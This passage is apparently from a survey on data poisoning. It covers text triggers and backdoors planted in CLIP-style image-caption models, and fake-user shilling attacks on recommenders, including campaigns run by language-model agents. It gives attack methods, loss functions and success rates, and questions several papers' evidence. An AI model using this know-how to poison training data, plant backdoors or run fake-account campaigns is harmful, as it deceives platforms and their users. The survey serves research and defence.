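They repeated the experiment with one or both encoders frozen. The highest-ranked aeroplane appeared at an average position of 2.2 in the search results when both encoders could change, 3.0 when only the image encoder could, 3.5 when only the text encoder could, and 47.9 when neither could. A lower number means a more successful attack. Training can therefore link a picture to a false caption by changing either encoder, which is why Carlini and Terzis needed varied captions to make it change how the picture is encoded.

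Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, made the captions themselves more effective. Most of the words in a caption for a boat may describe a beach or a crowd, which weakens the link with boats. Their program selects captions whose background details suit the wanted class, then generates more like them. They trained models from scratch on 1 million pairs, with 35 poisoned captions for each of 24 target pictures. The attack succeeded for 23 of the 24 targets, compared with 15 for the earlier method of Yang, He and colleagues.

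Yao and colleagues also put triggers in the text. After a model was trained on poisoned pairs, adding "Please return high-quality results" to an unrelated search made a boat picture the top result 98.7 per cent of the time on Conceptual Captions, compared with 0.4 per cent without poisoning. A text trigger doesn't have to survive cropping or compression, but it must appear in the search. The attacker would need to choose a phrase that people already use or find a way to add the trigger to their searches.

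### Do the early results hold up?

Later experiments also found that these attacks work, often with higher success rates. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, measured a success rate of 93.75 per cent for attacks on single pictures, using a dataset of 1 million pairs. Huang, Erfani and colleagues repeated the patch attack on the 2.3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions that they could still download. With 0.01 per cent poison, it succeeded 100 per cent of the time, twice the original success rate. It also succeeded 100 per cent of the time on a dataset of about 12 million pairs. One possible reason for the increase is that they captioned the poison with standard sentences like those used in zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis took captions for their backdoors from the training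 data.

Other triggers are less dependable than the plain patch. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reported that the method works equally well with blended pictures and with WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the image. In tests by Huang, Erfani and colleagues with 0.1 per cent poison, WaNet succeeded 83.8 per cent of the time with a ResNet-50 image encoder but only 12.2 per cent with a larger vision transformer, a newer type of network. The plain patch succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on the transformer.

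Most of this research still uses small models and datasets. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) compares nine attacks. Its main tests use a ResNet-50 encoder and Conceptual Captions with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, which is 50 times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis reached 50 per cent success. The simulation of expired domains on LAION-400M described earlier was a much larger test. It used essentially the same attack on single pictures and succeeded for six of ten targets.

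### A backdoor that nobody planted

While searching Conceptual Captions for unusual pictures, Huang, Erfani and colleagues found 798 similar images with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These images made up about 0.03 per cent of the dataset, three times the rate that was enough for a deliberate patch attack. Nobody seems to have intended an attack, but the repetition could have had the same effect as one.

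To test this, the researchers started with one of the cake pictures and searched for a pattern that would make any image match the caption. The pattern they found for their own model worked on 92.4 per cent of ImageNet test pictures. Another, for a publicly released model trained on the 12-million-pair dataset, worked on 98.9 per cent.

This kind of search can sometimes find a pattern that fools a model with no backdoor. To check for this, the researchers twice searched for a pattern that would make pictures match "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns they found worked on only 45.4 and 13.1 per cent of pictures. This supports their conclusion, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark searches started from random values rather than a picture of a shark. A pattern that still looks like a birthday cake may also match a caption about birthday cakes for ordinary reasons.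 A more convincing test would be to remove the 798 pictures, retrain the model and see whether the effect disappears.

### Is a caption a label?

One could object that these attacks don't poison unsupervised learning, because a caption that calls a dog a banana is a false label. Carlini and Terzis write that their attack "directly follows how poisoning attacks work on supervised classification". *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CLIP as using "natural language supervision". Huang, Erfani and colleagues suggest that poison with standard captions makes the model behave much as it would in supervised learning.

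Poisoning captions still differs from falsifying labels. People write captions for readers and not to train a classifier, the captions don't come from a fixed list of classes, and the attacker can't choose the final classifier. But the attacker can state the false association directly in a caption, which is the main advantage of falsifying labels.

If the objection is right, the success of three poisoned pairs in 3 million doesn't show that models become easier to poison when developers stop using labels. Evidence for that would have to come from attacks on pictures alone, which typically poisoned 0.5 to 1 per cent of the data. Carlini and Terzis also compare their 0.01 per cent with the roughly 1 per cent needed for "clean-label" attacks on supervised classifiers, in which the attacker must leave the labels correct. The objection would make this comparison misleading, because their own attacker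 can choose false captions. Attacks that falsify labels would be a fairer comparison.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues ran a version closer to a clean-label attack, putting the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas. With a ResNet-50 encoder it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, but it took 0.07 per cent poison, seven times as much as the version with false captions. That share is still much smaller than in the attacks on pictures alone, but it amounts to about 1,600 pictures, while SSL-Backdoor used about 650 on its smaller dataset. The low percentage alone therefore doesn't show that captions make a clean-label attack easier.

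## How do fake users push an item up the recommendations?

Fake users create false links between items by clicking on them. These clicks affect what other people see because most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which shows people what similar users chose. Researchers have studied these "shilling attacks" for more than two decades.

In a typical attack, every fake user gives the target item a click or a top rating. Each fake user also rates other items, known as filler items, because an account with a single click would look suspicious and have little influence. Attacks differ mainly in how they choose the filler items.

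### Profiles made by hand

In a random attack, the attacker picks the filler items at random and draws their ratings from a normal distribution fitted to all the ratings in the system. A bandwagon attack includes popular items among the filler. In one common version, a tenth of the filler items come from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and the rest are picked at random.

Clicking on popular items helps fake users promote a target because those items connect it to many real users. Suppose a recommender gives every user and item a vector and scores items by dot product, as in the earlier BPR example. A fan of a hit film has the vector (1, 0), the film has (0.9, 0.1) and the target has (0, 0.2), so the fan's scores are 0.9 for the film and 0 for the target. A fake user who clicks on the hit and similar films might end up with the vector (0.8, 0.2). Training moves a clicked item towards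 the user who clicked on it, so the fake user's click on the target might add a tenth of that vector to the target's. The fan's score for the target is then 0.08, and after ten such fake users it is 0.8, even though the fan has had no contact with the fake accounts. In practice, the steps shrink as training goes on, and real users' clicks pull the target the other way.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single item to help promote the target, instead of relying on general popularity. It tests each candidate on a surrogate model and chooses the one that is easiest to promote to the intended audience. The fake users then promote this item and also click on the target, so the target benefits from the association. On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, the attack reached an HR@20 of 1.14 per cent among the intended audience when fake users equalled 0.1 per cent of real ones,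 and 0.38 per cent when they equalled 0.05 per cent. The closest comparable attack scored zero in both cases.

One of the four datasets in the study has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05 per cent of them is three accounts. On a platform with a million users, the same share is 500 accounts. Results from three accounts are weak evidence of what 500 would do there.

### Optimising the fake ratings

Handmade profiles follow a fixed recipe, which makes them easier to detect, as Wang and colleagues note. Later attacks choose the ratings by optimisation. The 2016 paper *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* did this for matrix factorisation, the family of recommenders that score items with user and item vectors. Its attack repeatedly adjusts the fake ratings in the direction that most improves the attacker's objective, bringing them back within the allowed limits after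 each step.

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) did the same for recommenders that treat ratings as a network, with each user connected to the items they have rated. For each user, the recommender simulates a random walk that starts from that user, moves along the connections and sometimes jumps back to the start. It recommends the unrated items that the walk visits most often.

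A fake user gives the random walk a new route from a real user to a filler item, then to the fake user, then to the target. If 99 real users and one fake user have given a filler film the same rating, a walk leaving the film goes to the fake user one time in 100. If only nine real users have given it that rating, the walk goes there one time in ten. A popular filler item therefore links the target to more users, but each link is weaker. Since each user is recommended only the top few items, weak links to many users may produce no recommendations.

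Fang and colleagues searched for the fake ratings that would put the target item in the most recommendation lists. With fake users equal to 1 per cent of real ones, their attack got an unpopular item recommended to about 580 times more users in the best case. That increase was from a starting point close to zero. In one comparison, the attack raised an unpopular item's hit ratio to only 0.4 per cent, while an attack designed for another type of recommender left it at 0.0.

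### Attacking a neural network

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. Their aim was to maximise the target's hit ratio while limiting each fake user to 30 filler items. The hit ratio is hard to optimise directly because it changes only when the target enters or leaves somebody's list. They replaced it with a loss that also registers progress towards the list. For a real user u with the top-K list $L_u$, the loss is

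$$\ell_u = \max\Big\{\min_{i \in L_u} \log \hat{y}_{ui} - \log \hat{y}_{ut},\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

where $\hat{y}_{ui}$ is the predicted score of item i for that user and t is the target. The loss compares the target with the lowest-scoring item on the list. If that item scores 0.5 and the target 0.2, the loss is log 2.5, or about 0.92. The constant κ sets how far above the threshold the attacker tries to push the target. With κ = 1, there is nothing more to gain from a user once the target scores about 2.7 times as high as the lowest item on the list.

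To avoid solving the two-level problem exactly, Huang and colleagues reversed it. They trained a surrogate to behave as the victim would after a successful attack, and then used it to predict what a fake user in that situation would like. The surrogate's loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{surrogate}} = L + \lambda\Big(\lVert \hat{y}_v \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_{u} \ell_u\Big)$$

where L is the recommender's ordinary training loss and $\hat{y}_v$ is the list of predicted scores for the fake user v. The squared term discourages high scores for too many items at once, the sum covers the real users who haven't rated the target, and λ and η are weights.

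The attacker builds the fake users one at a time. Each fake user first gives the target the highest rating. The attacker then trains the surrogate with the ordinary loss until it predicts real users' preferences well, and afterwards with the combined loss. The first stage matters because the victim's developers will also train for accuracy, so an inaccurate surrogate would imitate their model poorly. Finally, the surrogate predicts the fake user's score for every item, and the 30 highest-scoring items other than the target become the filler.

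This procedure might choose the same filler items for every fake account. The attacker therefore multiplies each item's score by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks whenever the item is used. On the music dataset Last.fm, each use cut the weight to 30 per cent of its previous value, and no filler item appeared in more than two fake profiles. Varying the filler items also connects the target to a wider range of items.

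The table gives HR@10 when the number of fake users is 5 per cent of the number of real users. MovieLens-100K and MovieLens-1M contain film ratings. "Unpopular" targets had fewer than 6 to 12 ratings, depending on the dataset.

| Dataset and target | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | 2016 matrix-factorisation attack | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, random item | 0.25% | 0.78% | 0.81% | 0.90% | 1.51% |
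| MovieLens-100K, unpopular item | 0% | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.33% | 2.06% |
| Last.fm, random item | 0.24% | 2.16% | 1.76% | 2.10% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm, unpopular item | 0.03% | 1.18% | 0.94% | 1.18% | 1.61% |
| MovieLens-1M, random item | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| MovieLens-1M, unpopular item | 0% | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.29% | 0.60% |

In the paper's most striking result, unpopular items on Last.fm reached about 52.6 times more users, with the hit ratio rising from 0.03 to 1.61 per cent. The dataset had 701 real users after filtering, so about 35 fake users put such an item on the recommendation lists of about 11 real ones. Random filler items achieved nearly three quarters of that gain with no optimisation. Optimising helped much more for unpopular films on MovieLens-100K, where the new attack did about six times as well as the best alternative.

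The bandwagon attack did worse than the random attack on Last.fm, so popular filler items don't always help. The trade-off between wide and strong exposure may partly explain this.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know the victim's exact architecture. On MovieLens-100K, the attack still raised the share of users who were shown a random target item from 0.23 to 1.50 per cent, or from about 2 to 14 of the 943 real users. But this attacker still knew the algorithm and all the training data, and the attacker's model differed from the victim's only in the number of layers in part of the network. In another test on MovieLens-1M, the attacker knew the architecture but only 30 per cent of the ratings. The hit ratio fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.92 per cent.

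### When the victim uses another model

An attack tuned to the wrong recommender can be less effective than an untuned one. On MovieLens-1M, the attack designed for matrix factorisation promoted randomly chosen target items less effectively against NeuMF than an attack using random filler items did.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, try to make the poison less dependent on the surrogate. Ideally, the attacker would find the victim model on which the poison works worst and improve the poison against that one. Searching all possible models is impractical, so the method searches close to the surrogate:

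$$\min_{P}\; \max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\; L_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(\theta^{*}(P) + \Delta\big)$$

Here P is the fake data, θ\*(P) are the surrogate's parameters after training with it, and a lower L_atk means a more successful attack. In each round, the attacker trains the surrogate, shifts its parameters a distance ε in the direction that harms the attack most, and improves the fake data against the shifted model. The shift adds little computing time.

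Suppose ε is 0.05 and the attacker is comparing two sets of fake data. The first has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate and a gradient of length 20, so a shift of 0.05 can raise the loss to about 2.0. The second has a loss of 1.2 and a gradient of length 4, so its worst case is about 1.4. An ordinary attack would choose the first set, while the sharpness-aware attack would choose the second because that set's loss should rise less when the model changes.

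Xie and colleagues added this step to five existing attacks and tested them on five recommenders and three datasets, with fake users equal to 1 per cent of real ones. HR@20, the share of users who had at least one of five target items in their top 20, rose in all 75 comparisons. The table shows the results on MovieLens-1M for one of the attacks, RevAdv, which used WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, as its surrogate. LightGCN combines the vectors of users and items that are connected by clicks.

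| Victim | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with the sharpness-aware step |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |

The gains are largest where the victim differs from the surrogate, as one would expect if the method improves transfer. Using a more complex surrogate didn't solve the transfer problem. With LightGCN as its surrogate, RevAdv worked better against LightGCN but worse against WRMF and BPR.

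The 75 improvements are better evidence for the method than the proof, which assumes that the victim's parameters lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's. That assumption may not hold in matrix factorisation. Rotating all the user and item vectors together doesn't change any score, so two models that make identical recommendations can have very different parameters.

The absolute gains also depend heavily on the dataset. On Amazon-book, which has 52,643 users and 91,599 items, the sharpness-aware version of RevAdv raised the hit ratio against LightGCN from 0.158 to 0.188 per cent. If that increase applies to all users, about 526 fake accounts got the item recommended to roughly 16 more real users.

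### Fake users run by language models

Optimised attacks usually need a large sample of real users' ratings to train the surrogate. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, replace some of that data with a language model's general knowledge. Given a description of the target item, the model generates a profile of someone who might like it, with an age, a job and interests. It then rates items and writes reviews in character, taking into account the fake user's earlier actions. It also works the target's features into reviews of unrelated products, which gives the attacker a second way to influence recommenders that use reviews as well as ratings.

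In that attack, each fake user acts independently. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds a coordinator, also a language model, that directs the group. In each round, it can have some accounts promote the target while others behave like ordinary users or do nothing. It monitors the recommendations shown to its own accounts and changes the plan if the target stops rising or the platform seems to be ignoring their ratings.

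The AGAS attack raised the HR@10 of unpopular targets from 0.18 to 4.0 per cent on MovieLens-100K, using matrix factorisation trained with the BPR loss. The best earlier attack reached 1.36 per cent. On Amazon reviews, AGAS reached 1.61 per cent and the best earlier attack reached 0.58 per cent.

Coordination may explain less of this advantage than it seems to. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues ran AGAS and two earlier agent-based attacks on the same language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, AGAS reached 4.15 per cent and the other two reached 3.52 and 3.44. With Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, the figures were 2.24, 1.86 and 1.78. AGAS scored about 20 per cent higher than the next best attack in this test, whereas in the main comparison it did about three times as well as either of the earlier attacks. If the two tests used similar data, the main comparison probably ran the earlier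 attacks under less favourable conditions. The choice of language model also made a large difference to all three attacks.

### Making recommendations less fair

Fake users can also change how well a recommender serves different groups of people. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, tried to widen the gap in recommendation quality between men and women. They measured quality with NDCG, which is higher when the items a user goes on to choose appear near the top of the list. They chose each fake user's items and stated gender by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with larger rewards for larger gaps on a surrogate model.

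The table gives the results for LightGCN, with NDCG multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Men, before and after | Women, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 6.06 → 5.90 | 5.87 → 5.63 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
| Last.fm | 26.01 → 23.29 | 23.86 → 19.27 | 2.15 → 4.02 |

On Last.fm, the attack made recommendations worse for everyone, but more so for women. It added 60 fake users with 300 items each to a dataset of only 587 real users, a poisoning rate of about 10 per cent. On MovieLens-1M, adding 180 fake users, or 3 per cent, had a much smaller effect.

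Some of these differences may be chance. When the researchers attacked another recommender, NCF, on MovieLens-1M, NDCG rose by 0.36 for men and 0.27 for women, so the fake data seemed to improve recommendations for both. The gap between them grew by only 0.09, which is small compared with those shifts. On Last.fm, an older attack adapted to the same goal widened NCF's gap to 3.04, compared with 2.21 for the new method. The evidence that fake users can make a recommender less fair is therefore stronger for small datasets with many fake users than for larger ones.

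### Would this work on a live platform?

The experiments show that these recommenders are vulnerable, but the attacks' success rates may not carry over to a large shop or video site, partly because a target item there competes with far more items for a place in the top ten. Huang and colleagues, for example, cut the number of artists in Last.fm from 17,632 to 1,594 by removing users and artists with few interactions. Xie and colleagues found that adding fake users helped less on Gowalla, which has 14,007 items, than on MovieLens-1M, which has 3,232, and they attribute this to the larger catalogue.

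The usual experiment also adds all the fake data at once, trains the recommender and measures the result. On a live platform, the ratings arrive over time and have to get past the platform's screening. Mao and colleagues say they did not test their attack against a platform's full set of protections. AGAS responds to signs of filtering, but its feedback came from an offline simulation, in which it needed about 24 minutes to bring a target into the top ten. If a platform updated its recommendations once a day and the attacker waited for each update, AGAS's standard campaign of 18 rounds would take 18 days, which would give the platform more time to notice.

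Real users would react too. If shoppers click on a promoted kettle, their clicks will strengthen its position in the next round of training. If they ignore it, the platform may learn to stop showing it. A test that trains the recommender only once can't measure either effect, so it could underestimate a successful attack or overestimate a weak one.

There is some evidence from live services, but for a different attack. Fang and colleagues describe work by Xing and colleagues, who used forged web requests to add false entries to individual people's histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google, which changed what those people saw. This shows that live services respond to planted behaviour, but the attacker had to tamper with the history of every person they wanted to influence. Fake users have to change the recommendations of people whose accounts the attacker never touches.

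## What changes when a recommender learns from the order of clicks?

The recommenders in the previous section treat a user's clicks as an unordered collection. A sequential recommender also uses their order, so it can predict what somebody who has just bought a tent and then a sleeping bag will buy next. Besides making an item look popular, fake users can therefore teach the model that the item usually comes after some other item.

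SASRec and BERT4Rec are two widely used sequential recommenders built on the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Each model represents every item in a user's history as a vector and adds a second vector for the item's position. It then combines these into one vector, giving more weight to the items that matter most for the prediction, and recommends the items whose vectors match it best.

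SASRec reads a user's click history from left to right. Given a tent, a sleeping bag and a stove, it learns to predict the sleeping bag from the tent, and the stove from the tent and the sleeping bag. BERT4Rec hides random items and learns to predict them from the items on both sides. To get a recommendation, the developer adds a hidden item at the end of the history. Both models learn to predict items taken from the history itself, so a fake history gives them false answers to learn from.

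### Teaching a false transition

The simplest sequential recommender counts which items users choose immediately after each item and recommends the most common ones. Suppose 1,000 real users have moved on from item P, and only 60 of them chose the most common next item. An attacker then opens 100 accounts, each of which clicks on P and then on the target item T. T now has 100 of the 1,100 transitions from P, or 9.1 per cent, while the previous top choice has 5.5 per cent. The recommender will put T first for people who have just chosen P, although no real user has ever gone from P to T.

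When a recommender learns from the order of clicks, an attacker only has to make the promoted item follow one other item, P, more often than P's real successors do. If the tenth most common successor of P has 20 transitions, 21 fake users are enough to reach the top ten. In a ranking by overall popularity, 100 clicks might achieve nothing, because the leading items could have thousands.

However, T rises only for people who have just chosen P. If the attacker spread the same 100 transitions evenly over ten items like P, each would have only ten transitions to T, too few for T to rank first after any of them.

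A neural recommender uses more than the last item and treats items with similar vectors alike, rather than keeping a table of counts. A false transition from P may therefore also affect people who chose something similar to P, and what real users choose after similar items can weaken the false transition. Attackers therefore usually use a surrogate model to search for effective fake histories.

### Writing a fake history step by step

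*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning for this search. Its attack, LOKI, builds a history one item at a time and receives a reward based on how much the history should help the target items. Learning a separate strategy for each of 12,101 items would be slow, so LOKI sorts the items into groups, learns which group to use at each step and picks an item from that group at random.

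The reward can't come from the real platform, which may take hours or days to retrain its model. LOKI uses a simulator that combines the rankings of several recommenders. Retraining those for every candidate history would also take too long, so LOKI estimates the result with an influence function. When someone adds an example z to N training examples, a prediction f changes by roughly

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

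where L is the training loss, the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and the matrix H describes how sharply the average loss over the training examples curves around the current parameters. In a model with one parameter, suppose that N is 1,000, the gradient of f is 0.5, H is 2 and the gradient of L(z) is −4. The example would then raise the prediction by about 0.001. An attacker can compare many candidates this way without retraining anything.

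Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on Amazon reviews of beauty products by 22,363 users. They added fake users equal to 3 per cent of the real ones, each with 15 actions. Against FPMC, an older recommender that combines item-to-item transitions with matrix factorisation, LOKI got the target items into the top ten for 5.5 per cent of targeted users. Its advantage over handmade attacks was larger against FPMC than against a matrix-factorisation model that ignores order. One would expect this if learning transitions gives the attacker another way to influence recommendations.

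The test had only 20 target users, though, so 5.5 per cent is about one person. The attacker could also see every real user's history. Zhang and colleagues say they left the victim model out of the simulator, but they also say the simulator combined all the methods. If it included the victim's method, the test was too easy.

### Copying the victim by asking for recommendations

Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, studied an attacker who has no real histories and can only submit made-up ones to the recommender and see the top 100 items it returns for each. They also considered LOKI impractical against deep networks, because working with H takes too much computation.

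In model extraction, the attacker starts with a history of one random item, adds one of the recommended items and queries the recommender again. Because the recommender suggests every item after the first, the invented history resembles a real one. The attacker then trains a surrogate model to rank the returned items in the same order and to place them above items that weren't returned.

With 5,000 invented histories, the surrogate and the victim shared 57 per cent of their top-ten recommendations on average, compared with 45 per cent with random histories. The overlap was 75 per cent for a recommender called NARM on the film ratings of MovieLens-1M, but only 29 per cent for BERT4Rec on Amazon beauty products, where the average user has nine interactions. The surrogates predicted users' next choices nearly as well as the victims did, so a surrogate can be accurate without closely matching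 the victim's recommendations.

The figure of 5,000 queries understates how many requests the attack needs. Yue and colleagues count each history as one query, but the attacker needs a new list of recommendations after every item. On MovieLens-1M, where the histories had 200 items, that comes to about a million lists. A platform could slow this down by limiting requests.

The attacker poisons the victim with fake histories that alternate between the target and items the surrogate scores as unlikely to appear with it. This is meant to train the victim to predict the target after almost any item. Against SASRec, adding fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones raised the NDCG of moderately popular beauty products from 0.030 to 0.309. On MovieLens-1M, NDCG rose only from 0.034 to 0.067.

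These scores are hard to compare with hit ratios elsewhere because Yue and colleagues ranked each target against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. The beauty dataset has 54,542 items. If a product ranked 5,000th among them, shoppers would be unlikely to see it, but only about nine of the 100 random items would rank above it, so it would place about tenth in this test.

### Promoting an item without spoiling the rest of the list

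A platform may notice an attack if its recommendations get worse. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, argue that many attacks cause this damage because of the loss they use. Let $\hat{y}_{ui}$ be the surrogate's score of item i for user u, $\Gamma_u$ the user's top-K list and t the target. A common attack loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{pair}} = \sum_{u}\sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} g\left(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{ut}\right), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

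where the constant b sets how gradually g rises. The attacker can lower this loss by raising the target's score or by lowering the scores of the other items on the list. Those include items that the user really wants, whose scores ordinary training tries to raise. The attack and the training therefore pull the same items in opposite directions.

Their own attack, DDSP, uses the squared difference instead:

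$$L_{\mathrm{atk}} = \sum_{u}\sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} \left(\hat{y}_{ui} - \hat{y}_{ut}\right)^2$$

Zhao and colleagues call this a dual-promotion objective because they expect it to promote both the target and the items the user likes. Their formulas only partly support this. If a user's favourite item scores 3 and the target scores 1, reducing the squared difference raises the target but lowers the favourite, as the older loss does. The two losses differ once the target scores higher than the favourite: the older loss keeps widening the gap, while the squared loss narrows it by raising the favourite and lowering the target.

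The new loss is therefore lowest when the target and the favourite have equal scores. DDSP minimises it together with the ordinary training loss, which keeps the favourite's score high, so the target's score has to rise to match. DDSP also adds an InfoNCE loss that moves the target's vector towards the items on users' lists and away from all other items.

The attacker can use these losses only to train the surrogate, which then generates the fake histories. Those histories are the only part of the attack that reaches the victim. A surrogate trained to favour the target tends to recommend it repeatedly, so its histories would look suspicious and would link the target to few other items.

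DDSP therefore never repeats an item within a history and scores each possible continuation s by

$$r(s) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar{y}(s) + \lambda\,\bar{d}(s)$$

where $\bar{y}(s)$ is the average predicted score of the items in the history, $\bar{d}(s)$ is the average distance between their vectors, and λ sets the importance of variety. With λ = 0.3, a history with an average score of 0.9 and an average distance of 0.2 gets 0.69. A more varied one, with 0.8 for both, gets 0.80 and wins. In the experiments, moderate values of λ worked best. With too much variety, the items in a history have little to do with one another, and the victim learns no clear association.

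In the main tests, the attacker could see 10 per cent of the real interactions, used SASRec as the surrogate and never queried the victim. The attacker added fake users equal to 1 per cent of the number of real users, each with as many interactions as the average real user. The target was an unpopular item. The victims were SASRec and CL4SRec, which adds contrastive learning. The table gives the share of real users whose top ten included the target. It also gives the model's accuracy, which is the share of real users whose top ten included the item they chose next. "Random fake users" click on the target and on random items. The DDSP figures are for the version that compares several partial histories before choosing one.

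| Amazon dataset and victim | Target: no attack | Target: best earlier attack | Target: DDSP | Accuracy: no attack | Accuracy: random fake users | Accuracy: DDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.01% | 3.51% | 4.29% | 7.70% | 7.30% | 7.32% |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | about 0% | 2.67% | 3.17% | 7.56% | 7.27% | 7.33% |
| Sports, SASRec | 0.03% | 2.98% | 5.94% | 3.68% | 3.50% | 3.55% |
| Sports, CL4SRec | 0.06% | 3.27% | 4.07% | 3.69% | 3.48% | 3.64% |
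| Toys, SASRec | 0.02% | 4.30% | 4.66% | 8.33% | 8.01% | 8.17% |
| Toys, CL4SRec | 0.05% | 4.06% | 4.32% | 8.27% | 7.98% | 8.00% |

In the first row, about 224 fake users raised the number of real users with an obscure product in their top ten from about two to roughly 960. DDSP promoted the target best in all six settings, although an earlier attack did better on Toys when Zhao and colleagues counted the top 20. Removing the diversity rule lowered the simpler version of DDSP's result from 5.46 to 4.61 per cent against SASRec on Sports and from 4.04 to 3.34 per cent on Beauty, but made little difference on Toys.

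The accuracy figures don't fit the paper's explanation very well. Adding random fake users involves no attack loss, yet accuracy fell slightly further with them than with DDSP in every row. Much of the drop probably comes from adding fake histories of any kind, or from ordinary variation between training runs, rather than from a conflict between two losses.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the small loss of accuracy that DDSP is hard to detect, but they didn't test it against a detector. A platform that tracks individual items could notice a product appearing on 960 people's lists instead of two, even if average accuracy hardly changed.

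### Fake users with nothing to promote

Average accuracy may be a poor way to detect poisoning. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello (2024) added fake users who weren't promoting a particular item. Some clicked at random, others favoured popular or unpopular items, and others kept to one film genre. Their number ranged from 1 to 20 per cent of the original users. Betello tested SASRec and GRU4Rec, which uses an older type of network, on data from MovieLens and from Foursquare, where people record the places they visit.

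Accuracy for real users changed little. With GRU4Rec, accuracy declined slowly as the number of fake users grew, but with SASRec it sometimes rose slightly, such as when the fake users on MovieLens-1M kept to one genre.

The recommendations themselves changed much more. Betello compared the lists from models trained with and without fake users by dividing the number of items the two lists shared by the number of distinct items across both. On MovieLens-1M the result was about 0.35, which means two lists of ten had about five items in common. On the Foursquare data from Tokyo it was close to zero.

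It isn't clear how much of this change the fake users caused. Training the same model twice on clean data from different random starting points can also produce different lists, and Betello doesn't describe comparing two such runs.

Large numbers of fake clicks had little effect on what the model recommended when they weren't aimed at a particular item. Fake users who favoured popular items didn't make those items more prominent. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, popular films made up 5.73 per cent of recommendations without fake users and 5.68 per cent with fake users who favoured popular films. Fake users who favoured unpopular films reduced the share only to 5.45 per cent.

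### Changing a real user's history

In a profile pollution attack, the attacker adds or changes entries in a real person's history, for instance through malware on that person's device. Unlike poisoning, the original form of this attack doesn't alter the model. Only that person gets unsuitable recommendations, because they are based on the altered history, and removing the false entries undoes the damage.

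Yue and colleagues tried both profile pollution and poisoning. On MovieLens-1M, profile pollution that added ten items to each user's history raised the NDCG of moderately popular targets against SASRec from 0.034 to 0.876, while poisoning raised it only to 0.067. Poisoning was stronger against NARM on the beauty data, where profile pollution added only two items per user. There, the NDCG reached 0.217 with poisoning and 0.106 with profile pollution.

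Two later papers use the term "profile pollution" for changing real users' histories before the model trains on them, which is also data poisoning. In *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker knows the model and the training data and adds one or two items to every user's history, choosing them with an influence function, as in LOKI. Against SASRec on MovieLens-1M, the attack raised the share of users with the target item in their top ten from 13.5 to 48.7 per cent and lowered the model's accuracy from 66.3 to 60.4 per cent.

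The starting figure of 13.5 per cent is suspiciously high for randomly chosen targets. With 3,416 films, the average film can be in only 0.3 per cent of top-ten lists. Du and colleagues probably ranked the targets against a small sample, as Yue and colleagues did. Their results also mostly contradict their claim that the attack works for unpopular items. For the least popular fifth of items, NDCG rose from 0.008 to 0.121 against SASRec on MovieLens-1M, but it stayed below 0.02 in all their other tests.

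The CREAT attack, introduced in *Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025), alters only some of the click histories, replacing a few items in each with the target item. It uses reinforcement learning to choose which items to replace. It is rewarded for placing the target among items unlike it, which should link the target to a wider range of interests. It is also rewarded for keeping the altered history similar to the original.

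CREAT raised the target's top-ten hit ratio from 1.7 to 14.3 per cent against NARM on MovieLens-1M, while the best earlier attack reached 10.7 per cent. It reached 26.0 per cent against BERT4Rec on beauty products, where no other attack exceeded 1.1 per cent. But when Su and colleagues tested each reward's contribution, they reported hit ratios for the full attack of 1.6 per cent in the first setting and 68.9 per cent in the second. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the size of CREAT's advantage is uncertain.

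### Recommenders that generate item codes

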